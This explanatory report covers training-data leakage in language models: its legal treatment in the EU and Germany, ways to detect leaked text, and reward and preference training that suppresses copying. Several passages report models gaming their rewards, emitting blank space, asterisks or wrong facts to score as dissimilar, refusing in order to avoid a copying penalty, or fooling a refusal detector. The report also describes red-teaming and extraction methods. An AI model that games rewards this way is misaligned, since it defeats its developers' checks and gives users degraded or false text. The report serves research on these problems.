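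Lemley and Cooper (2026) address this difficulty in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Cooper co-wrote the earlier essay, and Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in several copyright cases. They point out that copyright law has never had to resolve whether stored information that might or might not yield a work is itself a copy. American statutes and case law offer little guidance, and no American court has yet faced the question for a model. They expect judges to focus on function and find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely outcome under current law, though unsatisfying as policy.

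Under that test, ease of leakage could determine whether the model itself is lawful. For example, if a model asked for a song gives each correct token of a hypothetical 100-token verse a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole verse in about 37% of attempts. If the developer then trains the model not to reproduce the lyric and the probability per token falls to 90%, the verse will appear about once in 38,000 attempts. Most people would call the verse straightforward to extract in the first case but not in the second, although the change at each token is small.

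Under the Munich court's reasoning, the outcome would be the same in both cases, provided that someone could still recover the verse. Suppression would make GEMA's case harder to prove, because its evidence consisted of replies to simple questions, but the memorised text would still be a copy. The two approaches may differ less in practice than in theory. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* also describes the Suno ruling as concerning works that can be produced with relatively simple prompts.

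A court that adopted the "straightforward" test would need to decide whose effort counts. A user might find it almost impossible to get the invented verse by giving its title, but easy by giving its first two lines. The court would also have to decide how many attempts are reasonable, and whether to consider an expert who can retrain a downloaded model. Developers who rely on suppression would want narrow answers to these questions, while publishers would want broad ones.

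*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, criticises the first Munich ruling and would put less weight on the model's contents. It proposes holding developers liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates from training data, filtering outputs, making models unlearn particular works, and acting on complaints. Users who deliberately elicit and exploit a memorised text would bear the main responsibility. The proposal would reward developers for reducing leakage even when they can't prove that they have removed a memorised text, but it would leave songwriters without a remedy against a careful developer whose model still contains their lyrics.

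### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act already imposes a precautionary duty alongside copyright law. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers can show that they meet this and other duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

One measure in the Code's copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company. Under another measure, signatories agree to name a contact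 for rightholders and handle their complaints.

The Code lets developers choose their safeguard. It sets no threshold for the number of matching words or the rate of leakage, and it contains nothing about removing memorised works from the parameters. Either an output filter or training that penalises copying could be enough. Developers that only supply a model to others have more reason to use training, because they can't be sure their customers will keep a filter running.

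OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But signing the Code does not protect a company from copyright claims. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) emphasises that compliance with the AI Act was no defence in the Suno case. A company could therefore suppress infringing outputs well enough to satisfy the Commission and still lose a copyright case in Munich over what its model contains.

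### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators, has addressed whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model itself when it is trained on personal data. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, calls for a case-by-case assessment. The opinion guides regulators and does not directly bind companies.

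The board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. A model does not qualify merely because it consists of numbers. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download or query needs stronger evidence of anonymity than one that a few employees use internally.

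This is stricter than Lemley and Cooper's test in two ways. It covers small facts as well as substantial passages, and it applies even when an easy request doesn't extract them. Suppose a developer has trained its model to decline when asked where Marta Quill lives. If prompting the model with the opening words of the parcel notice still produces her address, the model is hardly anonymous.

The board expects developers to document their evidence that a model is anonymous. This can include how they selected and cleaned the training data, whether they used privacy-protecting training methods, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and attempts to make it regurgitate training data. If the documentation does not show this, a regulator may conclude that the developer has not met its accountability duty under the GDPR.

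A developer can lawfully operate a model that is not anonymous only with a legal basis for processing the data. One possible basis is a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not override. The board lists output filters that suppress regurgitated personal data among the measures that may tip this balance in the developer's favour. If the developer originally processed the data unlawfully, regulators can order corrective measures, including erasing the model.

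## DeepMind's search for training text in half a million chatbot replies

A developer that wants to penalise leaked text first has to find it, and nobody can read enough chatbot replies to do that by hand. Researchers at DeepMind were among the first to automate the search. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot, then checked every reply against the chatbot's training text. The chatbot and its leak rate are now out of date, but the method is still worth studying because it is simple and later research has exposed its faults.

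### The 13-word test

The chatbot was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had pretrained on web pages and other text. A hand-written prompt, rather than further training, made it converse like an assistant. The researchers also used Gopher to generate the questions, giving it the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" and sampling continuations until they had half a million different conversation openers, such as which book had most influenced the chatbot.

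A reply counted as leakage if it contained 13 consecutive words from a training document. The search ignored capitalisation, and punctuation missing from the training copy did not prevent a match. It flagged 1,709 replies, or 0.34%. In 106 of these cases the question had asked for a quotation, and in 393 the chatbot put the copied words in quotation marks. Other replies gave no sign of copying. When asked about books, for example, the chatbot listed favourites it had taken from a blogger's post.

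In 821 of the flagged replies, nearly half, the matching run occurred only once in the training text. Perez and colleagues' suggestion that any training data could therefore leak goes further than the evidence. Kandpal and colleagues' results, described earlier, indicate that a model is far less likely to output a particular sequence that occurs once in its training text than one that occurs ten times. But a large corpus contains so many sequences that occur once that the model will still output a few of them.

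The 0.34% also depends on the questions, since a list with more requests for quotations would probably have produced more matches. It can't be used to estimate leak rates in real conversations or in today's chatbots, which go through much more training after pretraining.

Suppose the little-known novel in the earlier harbour example contains this 18-word sentence: "The tide had gone out before dawn, and the boats lay tilted on the mud like sleeping cattle." A run of 13 words can start at any of the first six words, so an exact copy of the sentence contains six matching runs.

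| Reply | Longest run shared with the training text | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, copied exactly | 18 words | Yes |
| The same, with "cows" for "cattle" | 17 words | Yes |
| The same, with "ships" for "boats" | 9 words | No |
| "Before sunrise the boats leaned over in the mud like cows asleep" | 3 words | No |
| "Parcels for Marta Quill go to 14 Alder Row, Penwick", copied exactly | 10 words | No |

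All six runs include "boats", so replacing it breaks every match. "Cattle" is in only one run, so changing it leaves the other five matching. A copy of any length will pass if every 13th word is different. On a 300-word page, that takes 23 changes and leaves 92% of the words unchanged, so the page would still score about 0.92 on ROUGE-L, far above the cut-off of 0.5 mentioned earlier.

The parcel notice is simply too short to match. Most personal details are, and Perez and colleagues used a different test for them.

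### Searching for telephone numbers and other personal details

For each of four kinds of personal detail, Gopher wrote another 100,000 questions under a heading such as "List of questions that inquire about a person's phone number:". The researchers searched the replies for text in the right format, such as the nine digits of a US social security number, usually in groups of three, two and four. They then checked whether each number or address appeared in the training text.

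| | Replies with a match | Different items | Items in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |

The pattern search alone would have overstated leakage several times over, because only 17% of the telephone numbers, 13% of the email addresses and 4% of the social security numbers it found were in the training text. Many of these matches were harmless. About 200 of the 479 matching telephone numbers belonged to helplines, and 31 of the 32 matching social security numbers looked fake, such as 123-45-6789, though the other may have been real.

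Some of the matches were private, however. Seventy-two telephone numbers and 130 email addresses occurred exactly once in the training text, and some of those telephone numbers were real mobile numbers. The chatbot also almost always used telephone numbers that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text in the wrong context, for example by giving a hospital's number as its own.

The fourth search, for home addresses, found only one match, "1234 main street", which was apparently invented. Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was unlikely to give out valid home addresses. The search is weak evidence for that conclusion, because addresses vary much more in form than telephone numbers, and a pattern that matches "main street" may miss "Alder Row".

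### The proposed remedies

Perez and colleagues suggested giving a fixed reply whenever a user asks for a quotation, and generating a new reply whenever the first one contains quotation marks. If a reply copied training text without credit, the system could try again or, if the source was public, cite it. They also recommended blocking telephone numbers that are rare in the training text. A developer could also use the failures in training, either by directly lowering the probability of the bad replies or through reinforcement learning. They did not test any of these remedies.

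Judging by their own counts, the first two measures would probably not achieve much. Even if the two groups did not overlap, the 106 requests for quotations and the 393 replies with quotation marks would cover only 499 of the 1,709 cases, or 29%. A penalty on quotation marks might also teach a model to copy without them, which would make the copying harder to notice.

### False alarms

A text match can be a permitted quotation or a stock phrase, so a developer needs to know how much overlap is normal. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compares models with human writers. It uses "non-adversarial reproduction" to mean copying training text in response to ordinary requests that don't try to extract it.

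The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 such requests, including letters, tutorials and reviews. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text instead. They counted matching strings of at least 50 characters, or about nine words, a looser test than DeepMind's. Text that matched made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model.

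The human texts were stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. At least half the texts in each group contained no matching string. Film reviews still overlapped with web text by more than 7% on average, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of 80% or more, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

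So most people rarely trigger even this loose test when they write their own text. The models' extra matches are not necessarily all memorised passages. One was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write, while others appeared on only a handful of web pages. When the models wrote news articles about events from before their training cut-off, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. Memory therefore seems to explain much of the overlap, but the articles about later events still contained many matches, even though the models could not have memorised reports of those events.

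Requiring longer matches would remove most of the stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the models' texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Most of the longest matches contained computer code, and one was 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. But a standard licence can run to several pages, so length alone cannot distinguish permitted copying from leakage. A text match also doesn't show whether the model credited a quotation correctly, and Aerni and colleagues found that it often did not.

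The researchers also told the models to write only original text. This reduced the overlap for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, but some replies still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. Some providers already cut off replies that match existing text, although a filter that blocks matches can reveal what was in the training set.

Perez and colleagues recommend using a detector with many false alarms only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Training usually applies the reward without this check, so every false alarm penalises the model for writing ordinary English.

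### Misses

Text matching also misses many copies. *SoftMatcha* (2025), which presents a more flexible search tool, notes that exact n-gram searches miss paraphrases, spelling variants and changes of inflection. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, searched the training data of two families of open models for passages from six famous novels. The data contained many copies of each novel, but a search for a 140-word paragraph typically found none, because editions differ in their punctuation, quotation marks and line breaks, and a single difference prevents an exact match.

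A count of exact matches is therefore a minimum. In 821 of DeepMind's replies, the text that was counted only once may have occurred more often. The search ignored some differences in punctuation, but it would not have counted another version of the same passage with one word changed.

Shorter runs catch more copies but produce more coincidental matches, so *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) sets a minimum of five words. It measures coverage, the share of a work's words that fall within matching runs. The harbour sentence with "ships" for "boats" has matching runs of nine and eight words, so its coverage is 17 words out of 18, or 94%, although the 13-word test flags nothing. The reworded sentence in the table has no matching run of five or more words and still scores zero. N-gram scores computed during training, which a later section covers, involve the same choice of length.

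### Completing text that was not in the training data

A model that continues a passage word for word was not necessarily trained on that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They gave their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, the first 25 tokens of each training document, and it produced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

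Liu and colleagues searched the remaining data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of all of them. Many came from web templates, such as family-history pages that differ only in the surname. A much stricter filter removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This reduced the completions to about 1%, but it also removed 31% of the training data. The remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

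In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen the exact wording.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They took a recent text of about 1,000 characters and made many damaged versions of it, for instance by replacing about half the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original. A search of the fine-tuning data for long runs of the original text would have found nothing.

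An exact completion is therefore good evidence that a model trained on something very similar, but weaker evidence that it trained on a particular document. The difference hardly matters to a person whose address appears in a reply, but it matters more to a publisher that has to prove which copy a company used. It also affects developers who delete a document on request, because the model may still produce the text, even after retraining from scratch, if near-copies remain in the data.

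### Rare text is harder to trace through the model

People without access to the training data have to rely on membership inference. In *Investigating How Pre-training Data Leakage Affects Models' Reproduction and Detection Capabilities*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested several methods on 25 models with public or closely reconstructed training data. The methods had to distinguish training text from altered versions, mainly from the probabilities the model gave to each.

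Texts with personal information made up about 75% of the training data, copyrighted texts 19%, and questions from standard AI tests 0.1%. Detection became less accurate in the same order, at 66.7%, 64.6% and 56.6%. But for all three types, the models gave the leaked text a higher probability than a refusal about 55% of the time, which is not the same as how often they would output it. Reducing the amount of sensitive text might therefore make leaks harder to detect without making the model much less likely to produce them. A detector that first saw 16 labelled examples did about seven points better on average, and was no less accurate on copyrighted text than on the more common personal information.

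A weakness of this comparison is that test questions differ from personal details in many ways besides rarity. Nik Khah instead counted the copies of individual sentences and used a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test based on a model's loss scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, a difference within the margin of error. It reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. On this evidence, a few hundred extra copies make little difference to detection, and only very widely repeated text can be clearly detected.

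Nik Khah also found that models usually preferred an author's original word to a substitute, whether the sentence had appeared once or a hundred times. Kaneko and Baldwin used GPT-4 to paraphrase the originals for many of their comparison texts, so their detection rates may partly reflect the quality of the wording rather than memorisation.

### Searching trillions of words

A developer with the training data can find a phrase that occurs once as easily as one that occurs a thousand times. The usual method is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. The computer can then look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole text.

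*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool compares replies from the institute's OLMo models with the models' full training data of 4.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of average length. Starting at each position in the reply, it finds the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data.

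OLMoTrace ranks runs of tokens by rarity instead of setting a fixed minimum length like DeepMind's 13 words. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and puts the lowest products first. If 13 common tokens each make up 1% of text, their product is 10⁻²⁶. Five rare tokens that each occur once in a million have a product of 10⁻³⁰, so the shorter run ranks higher. This suits short texts with unusual names, such as the Quill notice. However, the tool keeps a set number of runs, about 23 for a typical reply, however ordinary they are, so a developer would have to add a threshold to use it as a detector. Its creators also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

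Index size is becoming less of an obstacle. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) reduced the index to 7% of the size of a standard suffix array and indexed 46 terabytes of internet text in 50 days on a single machine. It still searches for exact matches, so it would find the copied harbour sentence but not the reworded one.

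## Reinforcement learning that rewards text unlike the original

Once a developer has found the original of a copied passage, software can score each new output by how little it resembles the original, and reinforcement learning can use that score as a reward. Kassem (2023) tried this in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The experiment is still the most literal version of a leakage penalty, though researchers have since moved on to other rewards and algorithms.

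### The training loop

Kassem used three models from the open GPT-Neo family and 15,000 passages from the Pile, the public text collection used to train those models. The passages, each 200 tokens long, came from a benchmark for extraction attacks, whose creators had chosen text that was easy to extract. Kassem trained on 13,500 of them and kept 1,500 for testing.

1. The model receives tokens 101 to 150 of a passage as its prefix and writes a suffix.
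2. A program measures the similarity between this suffix and the true one, tokens 151 to 200, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is 100 minus the similarity.
3. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring suffixes more likely.

PPO uses an extra network to predict the reward. If a suffix scores better than predicted, PPO raises the probabilities of its tokens, and if it scores worse, PPO lowers them. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be the advantage, the amount by which the result beat the prediction. With Kassem's settings, PPO maximises this quantity for each token:

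min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive, raising a token's probability from 50% to 60% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. This reduces the risk that one batch with high rewards by chance will damage the model.

A second term keeps the model close to its original state. For each token, it subtracts 0.2 × log(p/p₀) from the reward, where p is the token's current probability and p₀ is its probability in the original model. Text that the original model would almost never have written, such as a page of blank space, gets a larger penalty. But the term also discourages changes most strongly where the original model was most certain of the next token, as in a memorised passage.

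### One changed word

The similarity score is SacreBLEU, a standardised version of a measure for judging machine translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the output's runs that also occur in the original, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score if the output is shorter than the original.

Kassem illustrates it with a sentence that gives Alice Green's name, her address at 187 Bob Street and her phone number, 226284. The model's version has "queen" in place of "bob" and is otherwise identical. Counting punctuation marks as words, both versions have 19 words. The changed word breaks one run of one word, two runs of two, three of three and four of four:

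SacreBLEU = 100 × (18/19 × 16/18 × 14/17 × 12/16)^(1/4) = 84.92

The reward is therefore 15.08. The altered version is still a privacy leak, because the phone number is correct. Applying the same formula to two other outputs shows how poorly the reward tracks privacy:

| Output | Similarity | Reward | Correct details it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with a different street name | 84.92 | 15.08 | Phone number and house number |
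| Original with a different phone number | 94.26 | 5.74 | Full address |
| "You can ring Alice green on 226284" | Below 5 | Above 95 | Phone number |

Changing the phone number earns a smaller reward than changing the street because the number comes at the end of the sentence and belongs to fewer runs. The third output earns nearly the full reward even though it contains everything a stranger needs to call Green.

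Kassem wanted the model to learn substitutions such as "12 red street" for "187 bob street", and describes them as paraphrases, although changing the address changes the meaning. The reward does not measure accuracy, so it encourages the model to replace memorised facts with plausible false ones.

### Results for three sizes and three rewards

Kassem tried two other rewards. One gave equal weight to dissimilarity and to a penalty on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a value of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The other rewarded low BERTScores. BERTScore compares texts using a second language model's numerical representations of their words in context, so it can detect similar meanings in different wording.

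Each cell below gives the average dissimilarity on the test passages (100 minus SacreBLEU), followed by the perplexity. Kassem calculated perplexity using the untreated model and treated low perplexity as a sign of fluent text.

| Model size | Untreated | SacreBLEU reward | SacreBLEU and perplexity | BERTScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 60 / 3.85 | 83 / 5.25 | 78 / 4.83 | 68 / 4.01 |
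| 1.3 billion | 34 / 2.18 | 72 / 3.65 | 52 / 2.85 | 53 / 2.64 |
| 2.7 billion | 27 / 1.92 | 71 / 6.10 | 81 / 8.60 | 62 / 4.46 |

All three rewards reduced copying and raised perplexity. Kassem preferred BERTScore because it raised perplexity least at every model size. The comparison of how much the generated text differed from the original is biased towards the other two rewards, because Kassem tested those models with the same measure used to train them.

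The perplexity figures probably exaggerate the loss of fluency. Memorised text has unusually low perplexity, so even a well-written new suffix is likely to have a higher perplexity than an exact copy. Penalising perplexity therefore partly rewards the copying that the other half of the reward discourages. Kassem did not ask people to rate the new suffixes and did not check whether the models had become worse at other tasks.

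Kassem counted a suffix as a near-copy if its similarity reached 75, a threshold that earlier researchers had chosen after examining many examples. Across 1,500 test passages, training reduced near-copies from 910 (61%) to 497 (33%) for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 1,036 (69%) to 321 (21%) for the largest. The largest model needed only about 20 minutes of training on four graphics processors. These reductions are large, but a leak rate of one in five on easy passages would not satisfy any of the rules described earlier.

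The model had received no penalty for the test passages, so it must have learned a general habit of departing from memorised text. This habit is useful because nobody can list every passage a model has memorised. It also suggests that the memorised text was still in the model.

Results with a longer prefix support that suspicion. When Kassem added the 100 preceding tokens, the average dissimilarity of the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 53 to 36. The untreated model had scored 34 with the short prefix, so an attacker with 100 more tokens of the passage could cancel almost all of the training's effect. Kassem presents the long-prefix results as a sign of robustness, because the untreated model copied even more in that setting, with a dissimilarity of only 9. Both readings are fair, but an attacker cares about how much text the trained model still reveals rather than its improvement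 over the untreated model.

### Shortcuts

A reward for differing from the original does not measure the quality of the text. Kassem watched the "paraphrasing" develop during training. At first the model wrote the same suffix in capitals or in lower case. Then it changed individual words or numbers, and later it replaced whole phrases. If training went on too long, it produced question marks or repeated one word. Outputting blank space was another shortcut to the reward.

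In one published example, the trained model's suffix for a software licence was little more than "com" and some asterisks, and it received a dissimilarity score of 99.95. In another, the suffix for an Ohio court notice was fluent but wrong. The original referred to a 45-day appeal period, while the new version had a stay ending seven days after the order. A sensible rule would have exempted both passages, because anyone may copy a standard licence and a court notice is useful only if its deadlines are right.

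Kassem's defences were the term that keeps the model near its original state, the two alternative rewards and a limit on training length. The perplexity penalty worked poorly on the largest model, where both dissimilarity and perplexity ended up higher than without it. The penalty may have been too small, relative to the reward for dissimilarity, to do much to keep the text readable. Dissimilarity rose by about 54 points from the untreated model to the trained one, which added 27 points of reward at a weight of one half, while the rise in perplexity subtracted only 3.3.

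Later researchers have met the same difficulty with other penalties. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) concerns models that answer from retrieved documents, so the copied text comes from the input rather than from memory. Under a penalty on copying, refusals had risen to 69.3% three-quarters of the way through training. A refusal contains no copied text, so it reliably avoids the penalty.

### Forbidden words and AI judges

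Kassem and several co-authors followed this experiment with DeMem, also in 2023. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) describes DeMem as using a negative-similarity reward to encourage paraphrases that keep the original meaning. Preference training on paraphrases, covered in the next section, has the same aim. This aim suits a rule against copying but not a privacy rule, which a reworded address would still break.

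Their own method, PURGE, needs no original passage. It is a form of unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. GPT-4 reads the model's answers about a famous person and extracts telling names and phrases, from which the researchers keep 50. An answer then earns 1 if it contains none of them and 0 if it contains any. PURGE replaces PPO with GRPO, which needs no network to predict the reward. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

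advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the overlap with correct answers about the targets fell modestly, from 0.52 to 0.42 on ordinary questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on adversarial ones. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses paraphrases outside the list, and that the knowledge may be harder to retrieve rather than gone.

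The all-or-nothing reward also slows learning. If every answer in a group contains a forbidden word, every reward is 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) tests a graded reward of exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of forbidden words and τ sets how quickly the reward falls. If τ is 2, an answer with one forbidden word gets 0.61 and an answer with four gets 0.14, so training can favour the smaller leak. Graded rewards reached similar levels of forgetting up to three times faster.

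The choice of reward strongly affects what the model does instead of leaking. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) compared four rewards, using ten famous people as targets. They wanted the model to answer on the wider subject without revealing anything specific about the person. The untreated models leaked on nearly every question. The larger ones leaked in nearly every sample, which left GRPO with no better answer to reinforce, so the researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples of broader answers. A separate AI judge then assessed replies to new questions. The figures below are medians across the ten people.

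| What the reward favours | Leaks, 0.5 billion parameters | Useful on the wider subject | Leaks, 7 billion parameters | Useful on the wider subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | 3% | 6% | 50% | 96% |
| No forbidden words and no refusal | 58% | 91% | 37% | 98% |
| A useful, broader answer, as scored by an AI judge | 1% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 7% | 9% |

With the plain word list, the small model mostly avoided the questions, and the large one often leaked the content in different words. The rule against refusals also had a loophole. Asked about Karl Marx, one model wrote paragraphs about its guidelines, which the refusal detector classified as an answer. When the reward favoured refusal, another model answered a question on Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", and the detector classified that as a refusal.

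The AI judge gave by far the best results, but the answers were not always good. When asked about the martial art Bruce Lee created, one model wrote about taekwondo and karate films and got some details wrong. Balbastre and colleagues tested only the model's top-ranked answer to each question, and they warn that random sampling, extraction attacks or further training might still recover the information.

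Other researchers have built these choices into their rewards on purpose. *RULE* (2025) trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), an AI judge checks whether an answer discloses the target knowledge and whether it is readable. The readability check serves the same purpose as Kassem's use of perplexity, but it does not favour text that the model has memorised.

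### Can a penalty teach the secret?

A developer who penalises a particular secret may have to include it in the training data. To make one exact password extremely unlikely, a model has to store information that distinguishes that password from others. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether a model could later use that information to produce the password.

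The model was Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters. Roger made passwords of 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26 possible tokens, so a guess at any one token has a 1 in 26 chance of being right. He trained the model in three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". No password occurred twice, so it could learn the format but had no reason to memorise any of them.
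2. Roger introduced 2,560 secret passwords, each repeated 60 times, always as the rejected example in a pair with a random password. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred example more likely relative to the rejected one. The model thus learned not to write the secret passwords after "regular".
3. While this training continued, Roger also taught the model to write 95% of the secret passwords after the word "reverse". He never trained it to write the remaining 5% after any word.

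The experiment tested whether "reverse" would also make those remaining passwords more likely, and it did, slightly. The probability of each correct token peaked in the third phase, averaging 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this made the typical password about seven times as likely as it would be under blind guessing. But a blind guess succeeds about once in 44 billion trillion attempts, so nobody could steal a password this way. The result matters because the probability should not have risen at all, and the effect was consistent over eight runs.

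The effect was also hard to produce. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the two prefixes were different and the passwords missing from the third phase made up less than a quarter of the total. Roger also had to freeze the second half of the network during the second phase. Even under these conditions, the effect was temporary. The LessWrong version, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, calls the set-up a "worst-case toy setting" and makes no claim about how often this happens in practice.

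Roger points out a simpler risk, which is that unusually low probabilities can reveal sensitive text even if the model never writes it. Suppose a developer penalises Marta Quill's house number until "14" has a probability of one in a million, while other plausible numbers remain near 1%. Anyone who can read the model's full list of probabilities will notice the gap and can guess the address.

The objection applies more strongly to DPO than to Kassem's method. DPO trains the model directly on the rejected text, whether or not the model would ever have written it. Kassem's method gives the true suffix only to the scoring program and trains the model on its own outputs, though the model can still learn from a secret it happens to write. Roger's motivating example is a model that happens to find a bug in its developer's code during reinforcement learning, receives the lowest possible reward for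 exploiting it, and memorizes the bug as a result. He expects long reinforcement learning runs could produce the same effect as DPO, but he did not test this.

Penalising a model for repeating text it memorised in pretraining gives it little new information. The danger is greater when a developer collects fresh secrets, such as leaked passwords or reports of security flaws, and uses them as examples of what not to say. Roger advises developers to limit the sensitive information in training data, even when it always receives the lowest reward, or else to show that the effect is very unlikely to occur. Kassem's results on unpenalised passages suggest that one way to follow this advice is to train the model on harmless memorised text and then test whether it also stops repeating sensitive text.

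## Training a model to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages

Kassem's reward penalised copying but didn't show the model what to write instead, and the model first learned to use capital letters. A developer can instead provide the alternative text. In *ParaPO* (short for paraphrase preference optimisation), Chen and colleagues (2025) paired passages that a model had memorised with paraphrases, and trained the model to prefer the paraphrases. Copying fell in every test, even from books that were not in the training pairs, but the first version also nearly stopped the model from reciting famous quotations.

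### Building the pairs

Chen and colleagues began with one million web documents. They gave a 64-token prefix from each document to Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and compared its continuation with the real one. They kept the 16,000 passages (1.6%) that the model continued most faithfully. They then instructed a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to rewrite each passage in different words while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length.

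This procedure finds text that the model has memorised, whether or not any rule forbids copying it. One published example is a medical centre's job advertisement that begins "Located in Nashville, Tennessee", which the paraphrase changes to "Situated in Nashville, Tennessee". Another is a question about a software fix. Few people would object if a chatbot repeated either. The method relies on the model generalising, so that training it to depart from memorised advertisements also makes it depart from memorised novels.

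### The loss, with one invented pair

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Roger also used in the password experiment. PPO, Kassem's algorithm, needs a reward for each text the model writes, whereas DPO needs only a fixed list of pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the method from a correspondence between language models and reward functions. The change in a text's log probability since the start of training acts as its reward, so the developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The loss for one pair is:

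L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

- y₊ is the preferred text, here the paraphrase, and y₋ is the rejected text, here the memorised original.
- x is whatever comes before them, such as a prompt.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training.
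- β sets how strongly a change in log probability counts. Chen and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In this example, the original is the novelist's harbour sentence and the paraphrase is "Before sunrise the boats leaned over in the mud like cows asleep". The untrained model gives the original a hypothetical log probability of −2 (about one chance in seven) and the paraphrase −30. The table shows the loss at the start and at two possible later points. The margin is the number inside σ.

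| | Log probability of original | Log probability of paraphrase | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | −30 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Later, first possibility | −17 | −27 | 0.1 × (3 + 15) = 1.8 | 0.153 |
| Later, second possibility | −27 | −35 | 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2.0 | 0.127 |

In the first possibility, the original's probability has fallen to about one in 24 million, as the developer wants, but the original is still about 22,000 times as likely as the paraphrase. DPO rewards movement away from the starting point and does not require the preferred text to become the more likely one. Training also pushes less hard as the margin grows. At a margin of 1.8, each step pushes less than a third as hard as at the start.

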